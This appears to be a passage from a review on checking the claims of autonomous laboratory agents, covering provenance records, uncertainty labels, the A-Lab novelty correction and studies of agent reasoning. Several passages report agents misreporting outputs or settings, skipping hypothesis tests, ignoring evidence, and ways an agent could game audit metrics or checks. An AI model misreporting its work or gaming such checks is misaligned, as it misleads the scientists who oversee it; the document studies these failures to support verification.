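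### Keeping a scientist's doubts

A label can also record how firmly a person stated something. Suppose a chemist writes in a notebook, "Scan 2 looks odd, the holder may have slipped." If an agent deletes scan 2 because of this note, it has treated a doubt as a decision. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this "uncertainty laundering" in *Notes2Skills*. The opposite error is to treat a firm instruction, such as "The holder broke, do not use scan 5", as just an opinion.

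Notes2Skills uses a language model to find statements that should affect later work and label each one as FACT, JUDGMENT or SUGGESTION. A FACT is something the author stated without hedging, whether or not it is true. Ordinary code then turns the statements into instructions for an agent, keeping each one's label and original wording. In a test with 149 statements, this step preserved every label, as expected, because the code simply copies them.

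The harder test used 48 recordings from three nanopore experiments, which detect molecules by how they change an electric current through a tiny hole. Claude Sonnet 4.5 decided whether to keep each recording, send it for review, cut it short, change the detection threshold or skip it. In the full system, code allowed drastic actions, such as skipping a recording, only if both the notes and the signal supported them.

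| Version | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list of actions, no checking code | 5 of 17 | 2 of 22 | 8 of 9 | 15 of 48 |
| Full system, labels checked by people | 15 of 17 | 22 of 22 | 7 of 9 | 44 of 48 |
| Full system, labels from a language model | 14 of 17 | 15 of 22 | 2 of 9 | 31 of 48 |

The simple version also included the certainty labels, so labels alone did not prevent mistakes. The two versions had different prompts as well, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the checking code.

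The last row shows the results when no person checks the labels. The language model found at least 87% of the genuine instructions in every session, but in two sessions more than half of the items it marked as instructions were not instructions. The code then preserved these mistakes, so in this test assigning the right label was a bigger problem than keeping it.

### Stopping a guess from becoming an observation

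Labels can also get lost in an agent's long-term memory. Suppose the furnace agent saves the note "Sample 17 contains a new phase" after its search finds nothing. A month later it finds the note and reports the discovery as an established fact, without searching again.

He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, address this problem by giving every stored item a type. The types fall into three groups:

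- Grounded items are observed events and reports from an identified person.
- Derived items are calculations, interpretations and recorded beliefs, with links to whatever they depend on.
- Unverified items include hypotheses, unchecked search results and the model's own background knowledge.

Nothing that depends on an unverified item can become an observation or an attributed report. The note about the new phase would therefore remain a hypothesis, no matter how often the agent retrieved it. A later measurement would create a new item and leave the old note unchanged.

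A second rule prevents the agent from counting the same evidence twice. If R_u and R_v are the sets of original sources behind items u and v, then

u and v are independent if R_u ≠ ∅, R_v ≠ ∅ and R_u ∩ R_v = ∅

Two items count as independent only if both have original sources and they share none. If the 62% appears in a notebook, a summary and a draft, all three lead back to one scan, so they don't confirm one another. But two scans of sample 17 produce separate files, so they could count as independent even though both contain the same diffractometer's bias. To avoid this, a laboratory would have to treat the diffractometer as a shared source.

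He and Yu tested the rules on 24 cases, 19 of which contained a statement that the agent should not make without qualification. With typed claims, the software let through none of the 19 and allowed all five legitimate statements. A version that looked only at source tags let through 18, and one without checks let through all 19. He and Yu wrote the cases as structured data, so the test shows that the software follows its rules but not that it can extract claims from ordinary text. The cases also concern an agent's statements about itself and its user, such as whether the user gave permission for something, rather than scientific findings.

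### Withdrawing a claim

The same system can withdraw support for a claim when its evidence turns out to be wrong. A claim remains supported only if at least one complete chain of evidence is still valid. If the laboratory discovers that the diffractometer was faulty and revokes the scan of sample 17, Claim A loses its support unless another measurement supports it separately.

In *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) at Argonne National Laboratory propose a similar approach for research. They store each claim as a separate record, instead of leaving it inside a paragraph, and link the record to the exact evidence and to every verdict on the claim. The history of Claim C might look like this:

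| Event | What the log gains | Latest verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes the claim | Links to the X-ray file, the database search and the rule for calling a phase new | Supported |
| A crystallographer finds the phase in an old paper | A link to the paper and a new verdict | Contradicted |
| The agent revises its report | A new draft without the claim | Contradicted |

The original claim and its first verdict stay in the log, so people can correct the report without changing earlier entries. The separate links also help the crystallographer find the mistake, which could be in the measurement, the comparison with the database or the rule for calling a phase new. Anyone can then search for other drafts that used the same claim.

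Yin and colleagues have not yet evaluated the proposal. They suggest testing whether reviewers find unsupported claims faster with these records than with the best existing logs. They also leave open how finely to divide a report into claims, and the right level of detail may differ between fields.

### A citation need not be what shaped the answer

An agent can cite a genuine source that supports its claim but had little effect on its answer. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, measure this by removing one document at a time from the model's input and generating the answer again. They score a document's influence as

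influence = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in the citations

Both changes range from 0 to 1. The program then compares the score with a threshold and gives each document one of four labels.

| | High influence | Low influence |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| Not cited | Uncited but influential | Low influence |

In the paper's one worked example, the model received ten documents and had to say whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood shared a nationality. It answered correctly and cited the right two documents, but one of them fell below the influence threshold, and seven of the eight uncited documents were above it.

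The example is weaker evidence than it looks. The program normally sets the threshold at the median score, so about half of the ten documents will count as influential whatever their actual effect. The model can cite at most two, so at least three of these will usually be uncited. The average score was also 0.97 out of 1, so even the lowest-scoring document must have scored at least about 0.65. Removing almost any document changed most of the wording, so the score may reflect rephrasing more than a change in the conclusion. Faizan and Alharthi also ran the system on 7,405 questions, but turned off the influence test to save computing time, so it is unclear how common the gap is.

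For Claim A, a low influence score would not matter much, because the diffraction result supports the 62% whether or not it influenced the agent's sentence. Influence matters more when the agent explains a decision, such as its choice of 900 °C.

### Measuring how easy a report is to audit

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes four measures of how well a reader can check an agent's claims. Together they form the Auditable Autonomous Research standard, designed for agents that write research reports from sources they find. The last column applies the measures to an invented version of the furnace report, in which each claim has one citation.

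| Measure | Calculation | Furnace report |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path to their sources ÷ all claims | 3 ÷ 3 = 100% |
| Provenance soundness | Citations that support their claim ÷ all citations | 1 ÷ 3 = 33% |
| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts between sources that the report mentions ÷ all such conflicts | 0 ÷ 1 = 0% |
| Audit effort | Average time an expert needs to check a claim | (5 + 25 + 60) ÷ 3 = 30 minutes |

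Here, every claim has a traceable source, but only Claim A's source supports the claim. The yields don't show that temperature caused the increase, and the empty search doesn't show that the phase is new. The report also doesn't mention that two papers the agent found disagree about the effect of temperature. A score based only on coverage would not reflect any of these problems.

The second measure requires deciding whether a source supports a claim. The proposal is to score, from 0 to 1, how strongly the source implies the claim, and to let each field set its own threshold. A program that compares texts could produce this score for a cited paper, but a diffraction file would first have to be interpreted, and the interpretation may be wrong.

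An agent could also score well on contradictions by not looking for them, because the third measure counts only conflicts among the sources the agent retrieved. If the furnace agent had found just one of the two papers that disagree, it would have had no conflict to report. Rasheed and colleagues give only illustrative scores, so we don't yet know how existing agents would do.

Their definition of an auditable agent also requires that checking a claim take far less effort than producing it. Reviewers may use only the agent's output, its provenance graph and the cited sources, and an agent fails if they have to repeat an experiment. This rule makes sense for a literature review, but in the furnace laboratory it would stop reviewers from rescanning sample 17 with a weighed standard to look for glass.

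## Would these checks have caught the errors of a real autonomous laboratory?

The A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory in Berkeley, California, is a useful test case because its original claims, the criticism and the correction are all public. Its robots make inorganic powders by weighing and mixing the ingredients and heating them for four hours, then take an eight-minute X-ray diffraction scan. Software identifies the phases, and if the target makes up less than half of the product, an algorithm proposes another recipe. No language-model agent runs the A-Lab, and its first recipes come from smaller models trained on published syntheses.

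### From 41 novel compounds to 36 confirmed syntheses

In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days. They took the targets from a database of calculated crystal structures and removed every composition that appeared in a standard handbook or in recipes extracted from more than 24,000 publications. They acknowledged that this search was not exhaustive, but believed nobody had reported 52 of the 58 before.

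Six weeks later, on 8 January 2024, chemists at Princeton University and University College London posted a preprint criticising the work. The journal version, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), followed in March. Leeman and colleagues concluded that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds, in which some atoms are arranged randomly rather than in the regular order the database predicted.

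The A-Lab team responded about two years later with an *Author Correction* by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues in *Nature*. The corrected paper has a new title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

| | Original paper | Corrected paper |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Targets made | 41 (71%) | 36 (63%), plus 4 inconclusive |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% of 355 | 30% of 353 |
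| Meaning of "new" | No known earlier report for 52 targets | Absent from the data used to propose recipes |

Szymanski and colleagues removed five compounds from the list of successes. They removed one, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because they had mistakenly left it in the training data. After refitting all the scans by hand, they reclassified the other four as inconclusive because known phases could explain the same patterns. Independent reviewers assessed this reanalysis. Szymanski and colleagues also wrote that readers had misinterpreted their original claims of novelty, which meant that the materials were new to the platform, "not necessarily new to science".

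The correction does not contradict Leeman and colleagues' finding, because 36 is not a count of new compounds. Szymanski and colleagues count a synthesis as successful if it produces the target in either ordered or partly disordered form. Their corrected supplement lists an earlier report of the same or a closely related composition for 44 of the 57 targets, although one of those reports appeared after they submitted the paper.

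Much of the original work still stands. The robots ran for 17 days, and the algorithm found better recipes for nine targets, including six that the first recipes had failed to produce at all. For each of the 36 successes, the team found that only a fit including the target matched the scan well, though many samples also contain large amounts of by-products. But PubMed Central's version of the corrected paper still has the original claim of 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in a summary below the abstract.

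### Two faults in reading the scans

The first fault was reporting an ordered structure where a known disordered one would fit. Databases of calculated structures contain ordered compounds because the calculations cannot put half an atom of one metal and half an atom of another in the same position. In one target, Ba₂ZrSnO₆, zirconium and tin atoms alternate in a regular pattern. But Szymanski and colleagues list a 1996 report of a compound with the same composition whose zirconium and tin atoms are randomly distributed over the same positions.

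The two versions have the same strong diffraction peaks. The ordered version also has some weak peaks, because its arrangement of atoms repeats over a longer distance. By a rough calculation from the number of electrons in each atom, the first weak peak is about 0.5% as high as the strongest peak, so a quick scan can easily miss it.

The second fault was in the automated fitting, which Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe as below the quality that a human expert would accept. The A-Lab uses Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated diffraction pattern matches the measured one. A program learned to make these adjustments by trial and error, with a reward for reducing the misfit:

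R_wp = √[ Σ w (y_measured − y_calculated)² / Σ w y_measured² ]

Here y is the number of X-rays counted at each angle, and the weight w is 1 divided by the measured count, so noisier points matter less.

An invented scan shows how a low misfit can hide the first fault. The scan contains 850,000 counts, and the fit has an R_wp of 10%, which corresponds to a weighted squared error of 8,500. The ordered model predicts a weak peak that adds 50 counts at each of ten neighbouring points, but the scan shows only a background of 100 counts there. The missing peak accounts for 10 × 50²/100 = 250 of the error. Switching to the disordered model would therefore reduce R_wp only from 10% to about 9.9%, so the program would score the two models almost equally. Yet the ordered model is wrong by five times the expected noise at each of the ten points, and an expert who looked closely at that part of the plot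 would see that the peak was missing.

The program was also trained on only eight scans, all of a single lithium manganese oxide. Szymanski and colleagues then tested it on three mixtures of two known powders, and it recovered approximately the right proportions. This is weak evidence that it could handle the A-Lab's products, which included many different compounds and often contained several phases.

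### Which checks would have raised an alarm?

Nobody has rerun the A-Lab's campaign with the three kinds of check, so the verdicts below come from analysis rather than experiment.

| Error | Uncertainty estimate | Written rule | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known phases explain the scan as well as the target does | Alarm, if those phases are candidates | Alarm, if a rule requires a fit without the target | No alarm |
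| A known disordered phase is reported as an ordered one | Alarm, if the disordered version is a candidate | Alarm, if a rule requires trying the disordered version | No alarm |
| The automated fit is poor | Possible alarm, with suitable calibration samples | Alarm, if a rule covers missing and unexplained peaks | No alarm |
| A target is in the training data | No alarm | Alarm, if a rule compares the two lists | Alarm, if the record includes the training data |
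| A known compound is reported as new | No alarm | Alarm, if a rule requires a broad enough search | Possible alarm |

The A-Lab's phase-identification software already estimated uncertainty by running 100 versions of a neural network, each with half of its connections switched off at random, and reporting the share that predicted the same phase. But Szymanski and colleagues gave the software no earlier experimental reports of the targets, so the disordered versions were probably not among its candidates. All 100 networks could then predict the ordered version. If both versions were candidates, a well-calibrated program would either give the disordered one a higher probability or split its probability between them, which would give a chemist reason to look again.

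Conformal intervals would have needed more calibration data than the A-Lab's three test mixtures, which could have guaranteed at most 75% coverage with a finite interval. A finite 90% interval needs at least nine calibration samples, and they would have to resemble the A-Lab's products.

General physical rules would not have caught errors about disorder. Ba₂ZrSnO₆ has the same mass and total charge whether its metals alternate or mix, so both versions pass checks on mass and charge. A laboratory would need a specific rule, such as "before reporting an ordered compound, fit the version in which similar metals swap places". The A-Lab team did something close to this by hand. When the automated fit was poor, they tried disordered versions, using established rules about which atoms can replace one another. But they counted a good fit as a success, and nothing in the procedure then required them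 to reconsider whether the compound was new.

Provenance would have helped most with the leak. A program could almost instantly compare the 58 targets with the roughly 28,600 materials in the recipe database, provided the record identified the exact version of the training data. The record would not have helped with the misread scans, because the software had read the right files.

A label could at least have shown that the novelty claims rested on a search that found nothing. All 57 remaining targets had passed that search, yet the team later found earlier reports of the same or a closely related composition for 44 of them (77%). An exact search can miss such reports when chemists don't use whole-number formulas. For example, the target Na₇Mg₇Fe₅(PO₄)₁₂, which can also be written as Na₁.₇₅Mg₁.₇₅Fe₁.₂₅(PO₄)₃, is close to the Na₁.₇₉Mg₁.₇₉Fe₁.₂₁(PO₄)₃ described in a 2003 paper. A program that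 accepted only identical formulas would miss this match. If it also accepted similar formulas, a chemist would have to judge which matches matter.

### A fitting agent that can refuse

Ferreira da Silva and colleagues point to a newer agent for Rietveld refinement as a response to this case. Two of the roadmap's authors also worked on the agent, in a project called AgentBuild. A scientist writes a scoring rubric, a set of increasingly difficult tasks and a collection of background knowledge, and an automated builder constructs the agent within those limits. These materials stay the same when the underlying language model changes, so the laboratory can build a new version and judge it by the same standard.

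The important difference from the A-Lab's program is that the rubric rewards the agent for a physically credible fit and for flagging a scan outside its scope, so the agent has a reason not to force a match. A rubric that penalised every missing peak would lower the ordered model's score on the invented scan, even though R_wp barely changed.

The roadmap gives no error rates for the agent, so it supports the design only as a plausible remedy. A rubric is also a set of written rules, so it has the same weakness. An agent could produce a credible fit with the wrong structure if the rubric's author had not thought of disorder.

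### A similar dispute over a generated material

The A-Lab's difficulty with novelty is not unique. MatterGen, a model that Microsoft researchers published in 2025, generates new crystal structures with requested properties. As a demonstration, its developers had one of its suggestions, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen (TaCr₂O₆), made in a laboratory. They reported that the compound's measured stiffness was within 20% of the requested value, and disclosed that the tantalum and chromium atoms were disordered in the sample.

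Juelsholt and colleagues argued in 2026 that this compound, the showcase mentioned earlier, was a known phase from the training data. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cite the dispute as a sign that the problem extends beyond one laboratory or method, but they also count MatterGen among the models with experimentally supported designs.

The experiment supports the claim that MatterGen can suggest a compound that chemists can make and that has roughly the requested stiffness, but it does not show that the compound is new. If the critics are right about the training data, the experiment is also weaker evidence that the model can go beyond that data. A program that compares the suggestion with the training data could reveal the overlap, but only if it treats ordered and disordered versions of a structure as a match.

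### Right answers from poor reasoning

The errors at the A-Lab affected its reported results, so a good enough check of those results could find them. But a language-model agent can also reach a correct result through poor reasoning. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents based on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times in eight scientific areas. Some tasks had a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation, while others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, such as identifying unknown metal ions with reagents and flame tests.

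The team then analysed a sample of the transcripts. They labelled steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, and linked steps that depended on one another.

| Pattern | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| It gathered evidence and then did not use it | 68% |
| It stated a hypothesis without testing it | 53% |
| It revised a belief after contrary evidence | 26% |
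| It used several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

For example, an agent might add chloride to a solution, see a white solid appear and report that the solution contains silver. Lead also forms a white chloride, so the agent should test for lead before answering. If the solution does contain silver, the answer is correct, and checking only the answer will not reveal that the agent skipped this test. A check of the receipts would also pass, because the observation is real and the tool calls took place.

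Repeating the task is more revealing, because lucky answers are hard to repeat. In the two areas that involved identifying unknown substances, the chance that every run succeeded fell below 5% after four to six runs. Giving agents the opening steps of a successful run improved performance on routine tasks, such as building a machine-learning model. On the harder tasks, performance improved only when agents received almost the entire solution.

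The percentages measure habits, not error rates. Agents ignored evidence most often (82% of transcripts) in the routine areas, where they also performed best, presumably because a fixed procedure often works even if the agent doesn't think about each result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models tested, labelled the transcripts, but its labels agreed with human ones 95.7% of the time on a sample of 25 transcripts. Newer models may reason better than these three.

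A program could combine provenance with a written rule by checking the labelled links and rejecting any conclusion whose hypothesis has no link to a test. This check would catch the agent that never tested for lead. However, it would depend on a language model to label the steps correctly, and an agent could pass it by running a test that could not have changed the conclusion.

### What each kind of check covers

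The table below applies the same kind of analysis to the seven errors from the start of this reference. "Detects" assumes favourable conditions: suitable calibration data, a rule that covers the case and a complete record that the agent cannot alter. Uncertainty quantification includes error budgets for repeated tests.

| Error | Uncertainty quantification | Neurosymbolic constraints | Epistemic provenance |
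|---|---|---|---|
| The step was never run | Misses | Partly detects | Detects |
| The output was misreported | Misses | Partly detects | Detects |
| The plan broke a physical or safety limit | Misses | Detects | Partly detects |
| The measurement was misread | Partly detects | Partly detects | Misses |
| The confidence was too high | Detects | Misses | Partly detects |
| The result was picked from many attempts | Partly detects | Partly detects | Detects |
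| The finding was not new | Misses | Partly detects | Partly detects |

No check fully detects either of the two main errors in the A-Lab case, misreading a measurement and presenting a known finding as new. Combining the checks would help, but less than the table might suggest, because two partial checks can miss the same cases.

### Why a second measurement differs from a second program

Suppose ten of 100 phase identifications are wrong, three because the software misread a clear scan and seven because the scan does not contain enough information to identify the phase. A second program that reads the same scans can catch only the misreadings. If it catches 80% of them, 7.6 errors remain on average. A different kind of measurement that catches 80% of all ten errors would leave two on average.

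The A-Lab's correction shows this limit. Experts fitted every scan again by hand, but they could not reach a conclusion about four compounds from X-ray diffraction alone. Reading the same scans again is unlikely to settle those four cases.

Neutron diffraction could help with some of these problems. X-rays scatter from electrons, so they barely distinguish manganese, nickel and zinc, which have 25, 28 and 30 electrons. Neutrons scatter from atomic nuclei, and these three metals scatter them very differently. One of the A-Lab's targets, Mn₄Zn₃(NiO₆)₂, contains all three. Szymanski and colleagues list a study from 2000 that used both X-rays and neutrons on a compound of nearly the same composition and found manganese sharing positions with zinc and with nickel.

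The A-Lab team itself used a second kind of measurement to explain one failure. After several attempts to make CaCr₂P₂O₉, the team measured the elements in one product with an electron microscope. The ratio of phosphorus to metal was 0.37, compared with 0.66 in the starting mixture, so much of the phosphorus had evaporated. Diffraction had identified the crystals that remained but could not show how much material had left the crucible.

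A second measurement is a much weaker check if the agent controls it. The agent could send only the samples most likely to confirm its claim, or it could misreport the results. A laboratory can avoid both problems by choosing samples at random, sending them under code numbers and having the second instrument's software deliver its results directly to the reviewers. Such arrangements seem to be rare. Among nine research systems with fully closed loops, Ding and colleagues found only one with an externally validated check inside the loop, and it predates language-model agents.

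The second measurement should not share the first one's sources of error either. If the powder is contaminated, X-rays and neutrons will both measure the contamination, so the laboratory also needs a fresh sample, ideally made by someone else from different ingredients. No measurement at the A-Lab could have shown that a chemist had already described the disordered form of Ba₂ZrSnO₆ in 1996. Someone had to find the paper and recognise BaSn₀.₅Zr₀.₅O₃ as the same composition.

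## Why are these checks not yet standard in autonomous laboratories?

Routine checks could have raised some of the doubts about the A-Lab's results before publication. Each kind of check is already in use at some laboratories, but few laboratories seem to require them before reporting a result.

### How far adoption has gone

Ding and colleagues read the papers on 24 working research systems and recorded what each team had released or disclosed. The last column covers five systems whose results a physical experiment could check.

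| Released or disclosed | All 24 systems | The five closest to laboratory work |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 20 (83%) | 3 |
| Prompts | 17 (71%) | 4 |
| Random seeds or execution traces | 9 (38%) | 1 |
| How the team selected the reported result | 16 (67%) | 4 |
| Any method of checking novelty | 9 (38%) | 2 |

A seed fixes a program's random choices, and an execution trace logs its steps. Without them, a reader can inspect the code but may not be able to repeat the run.

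Most of the 24 systems do machine-learning research on a computer, so these percentages are not rates for physical laboratories. Five systems are too few to estimate such a rate. Ding and colleagues did not count error bars or rule checks, and did not test whether the released code runs. A second person reclassified ten systems from their abstracts and agreed with the original classification 90% of the time on released materials, but only 60% on selection and novelty. The last two rows are therefore less certain than the first three.

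The roadmap's evidence on physical laboratories is expert judgement rather than a count. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues reviewed 14 milestones they had set in 2025 and rated none as achieved, six as partly achieved and seven as open. They redefined the remaining one and added four new milestones. Four of the 18 concern verification or provenance.

| Milestone | Subject | Status in July 2026 | Target |
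|---|---|---|---|
| M7 | Near-real-time data processing and provenance for AI | Partly achieved | Year 2 |
| M8 | Language models that coordinate established methods, with verification | Partly achieved | Year 1 |
| M15 | Verification and validation throughout an experiment | New | Year 1 |
| M16 | A benchmark for reproducibility and efficiency | New | Year 1 |

Year 1 ends in about July 2027. The ratings are provisional.

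Newer work shows individual checks in use on real instruments. Uncertainty estimates may have spread furthest, because software needs them to choose the next experiment. Berkeley Lab's *Meet EcoBOT the autonomous lab standardizing plant microbe research* (2026) describes a robotic plant laboratory that uses a Gaussian process to find where uncertainty is highest and runs its next experiments there. But a laboratory that uses error bars to choose measurements won't necessarily include them in its final claims.

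The same software, gpCAM, guided the experiments in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*. A team of Claude Code agents ran X-ray measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory for more than 50 hours over three sessions, mapping how nanoparticles pack together in thin films. The system saved every message between the scientist and the agents, and another agent later used these messages to trace who had introduced, caught and fixed each error. The project combined uncertainty estimates with detailed provenance, but because the agent traced the errors after the experiments, its analysis could not prevent them.

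### Instruments, rules and records

Checks need instrument data, which may be hard to get. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that most instruments still ship without a standard control interface, and that adding one later takes a lot of work. According to Sisson, the A-Lab team had to rig up a fake finger in the lab's early days so that the robots could start one machine. A machine that software cannot start may also have no way to send a signed receipt.

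Someone also has to write the rules for each device. BioProAgent, for example, can enforce only the limits that people have entered in its registry. At Brookhaven, scientists and language models wrote the agents' instructions together. Some of this work saves time later, since setting up the agent team took 52 minutes in the first session and 16 in the third, but another beamline would probably need its own instructions and connection to the controls.

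*Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a similar limit at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. AutoLabs turns a scientist's request into robot instructions, and a language model checks them against a list that includes consistent units and correct transfers between plates. Its developers say the design could in theory work with other liquid-handling robots, but they tested it on one robot in one laboratory.

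There is also no agreed list of what a record must contain. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues consider the logging of prompts, decisions and tool calls a solved problem, because commercial products already do it, but they think it is still an open question what a record needs for science. The list could be long. For a single learned model, Alnasir says it may include the weights, the data preparation steps, the version of the training data, the random seeds and the numerical behaviour of the hardware. If the model retrains on new results during a campaign, restarting the campaign may require matching snapshots of the model, the simulation and the software that schedules the tasks.

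Liu and colleagues split the record of the Toronto dye experiment between two databases, one for measurements and one for the agent's conversations and tool calls. One refused request came after they had exported the log, so it is missing from their count of 12. They list as future work a single log that also covers sample preparation and human interventions.

People can disagree about what happened even when they have a complete transcript. Two people sorted 60 messages from the Brookhaven experiments into types such as idea, decision and correction. Their agreement was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The messages were chosen to include hard cases, but a standard that required a label for every decision would face the same difficulty.

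### Why it is hard to show that a check works

Before installing a check, a laboratory would want to know how many real errors it catches. Much of the existing evidence doesn't show this, because it comes from synthetic errors (NabaOS) or simulation (BioProAgent). Tests on hardware are often incomplete. The AutoLabs robot fully carried out two of the five test experiments, and the Toronto team has not yet tested a campaign in which an undesirable result pauses the work for human review.

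Agents also behave differently from run to run. Liu and colleagues replayed their stored measurements three times with the same model and data and a limit of four injections, and the agent found the best well twice. With a limit of eight, it succeeded in all three attempts.

Three successes are weak evidence of reliability. An agent that succeeds 37% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding three times in a row. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 95% of the time, a laboratory would need 59 consecutive successes in independent trials. A campaign of eight injections takes about two hours, so 59 campaigns would occupy the instrument for about 118 hours. Replaying stored data avoids using the instrument but costs money. The Toronto team planned 27 replays and stopped at 23 because the long ones required so many calls to the model.

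A new version of the model could make such tests outdated. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues examined 20 agents in production or pilot use and found that 17 relied on closed models (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). Some teams kept old models running beside new ones because they had fitted their prompts and tests so closely to one model that an upgrade could break the workflow.

Other studies suggest that teams often can't tell what an update has done. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 AI product companies, of which 63% had low confidence that model updates improved their products. At about 70%, developers did the testing as a side task. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) examined 2,611 recordings of an agent that conducts job interviews. The agent's measured reliability changed noticeably even between logged software releases, although the users and the judges scoring the agent may have changed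 too.

Although none of these three studies focuses on laboratories, a laboratory that relies on a company's model is exposed to the same updates and may have to repeat physical experiments to find out what changed. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues therefore recommend managing models like instruments, with recorded versions, regular evaluation and planned retirement.

### Costs and incentives

The evidence that false alarms discourage laboratories is less direct. Suppose a check wrongly stops 4% of sound furnace runs, which is the false-alarm rate NabaOS had on error-free answers. A campaign of 40 runs would have an 80% chance of at least one needless stop. If the stop came at midnight, the furnace might stand idle until morning. That risk is a good reason to hesitate, but it isn't clear whether any laboratory has switched off a check because of it.

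A check doesn't have to stop the whole campaign, though. In Toronto, the agent received a reason with each refusal and adjusted. For example, when another session was using the instrument, the agent resubmitted its wells one at a time.

Automatic corrections can also create extra work. Without a checklist, AutoLabs was better at finding wrong chemical amounts, but it sometimes inserted unnecessary steps into its plans, such as adding water again. Letting it consult previously validated procedures improved nearly all the experiments in one version of the system but worsened results in another.

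Teams may also neglect these checks because they are rewarded for output. Pan and colleagues surveyed people who build deployed agents, and 80% said they wanted to raise productivity, while 12% said they wanted to reduce risk. They explain that time savings are easy to measure, but showing that an agent reduces risk takes a long validation period. The value of an audit record is similarly hard to show, because much of it appears only when someone questions a result.

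Scientists are also rewarded for output. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cite a large study which found that researchers who use AI publish more papers and receive more citations. They also say that several of the best-funded companies in autonomous discovery, including Lila Sciences (about $500 million raised) and Periodic Labs ($300 million), have released little peer-reviewed validation. That may be because speed is rewarded more than checking, but young companies may also have few results to publish or want to protect their methods.

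Work between institutions raises legal questions. If an agent at one university controls a furnace at another, the universities need to agree on who owns the results and who pays for damage. A shared record would help settle disputes, but it could also reveal data that one side wants to keep private.

Nobody seems to have surveyed autonomous laboratories about why they leave these checks out. Missing interfaces and inconsistent agents are documented problems, but it is unclear how much they influence that decision compared with cost or habit.

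### The case for waiting

A laboratory may have good reason not to adopt all these checks yet, because its experiments already test the agent's ideas. A bad recipe gives a low yield however confidently the agent describes it. Such testing works well when the goal is to find the best of several measured options. In the Toronto replays, the agent never named a well as the best without measuring it. Experiments are a weaker check when the result depends on interpreting the measurement, as the A-Lab's correction showed.

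Standards can also come too early. One of the roadmap's 2025 milestones named specific protocols for communication between agents. Within a year, the leading standards were the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent, which connects agents to one another. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues had to rewrite the milestone. Agents are already using these protocols differently, with more of them writing code that calls several tools instead of calling each tool directly. A laboratory that had designed its records around the earlier protocols might have had to redesign them.

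Their solution is to standardise the interface but leave developers free to change how agents use it. A standard for records could similarly require laboratories to identify the sample, data file, instrument and model version for every result, but let them choose how to store this information.

The remaining argument for waiting is that people still approve the important steps. The protection this gives depends on what they look at.

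### What people check in practice

Outside laboratories, people supervise most agents closely. Using data from 2025, Pan and colleagues found that 68% of deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 74% rely mainly on human evaluation. The most common fields were finance, technology and corporate services.

Some laboratory agents work for much longer without supervision. The Toronto agent needed a researcher's approval only once for the whole campaign. The A-Lab, which now has an AI agent to interpret results and propose experiments, runs through the night. Sisson reports that when a rack jams or a sample spills, the work stops and a graduate student gets an alert, checks the cameras and tries to fix the problem remotely. A misread diffraction scan causes no physical fault, so it may not trigger an alert.

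The speed of autonomous laboratories also makes it harder for people to check their results. Sisson reports that the A-Lab runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. If checking a result took a tenth of the time a person needs to produce one, a full-time reviewer could check only a tenth of the laboratory's output.

Reviewers also need to know the instrument. According to Rock-Torcivia, an expert systems engineer greatly improved AutoLabs's plans but still missed some errors, including omitted stirring commands, caps assigned to the wrong plate and a delay that disabled a timed experiment. When non-experts answered the system's questions, the plans were less accurate than when the system decided alone. Requiring human approval of every plan could therefore give false reassurance if the reviewer lacks the right expertise.

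The Brookhaven transcripts show in more detail what a reviewer can contribute. In the three sessions, 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections were for mistakes that the scientist caught in the agents' work. The 8% figure comes from a session in which the lead agent had a smaller context window and the software had to condense its history 21 times. The specialised agents then corrected many of the lead agent's statements about their work.

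In one case, the lead agent had confirmed that the minimum distance between measurements was 0.01 millimetres, but the scientist saw from a plot that the points still lay on a 0.05-millimetre grid. Another agent then corrected the code. A record of the settings alone would have shown the right value, so finding the error required comparing the setting with the measurements.

The agents caught the scientist's mistakes too, including a wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten. In 59 to 68% of corrections, more than one participant was involved in introducing, finding or fixing the error. These figures come from one scientist at one beamline and exclude errors that nobody noticed. Claude Opus 5.5 did the classification, and human annotators confirmed 62 to 86% of the chains of events they checked.

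*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a similar division of work with VERID, part of the wet-laboratory project that Google Research announced in October. In one case, an agent noticed that a result did not match what it expected and suggested an explanation, but the human operator found the cause. In another, the agent diagnosed the faults itself, and the operator only decided which limitations to accept and which to try to overcome.

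In all three laboratories, people approved plans and also compared the agents' work with what had happened at the instrument. Approving a plan before the run would not have revealed the 0.05-millimetre grid.

### Efforts to make the checks routine

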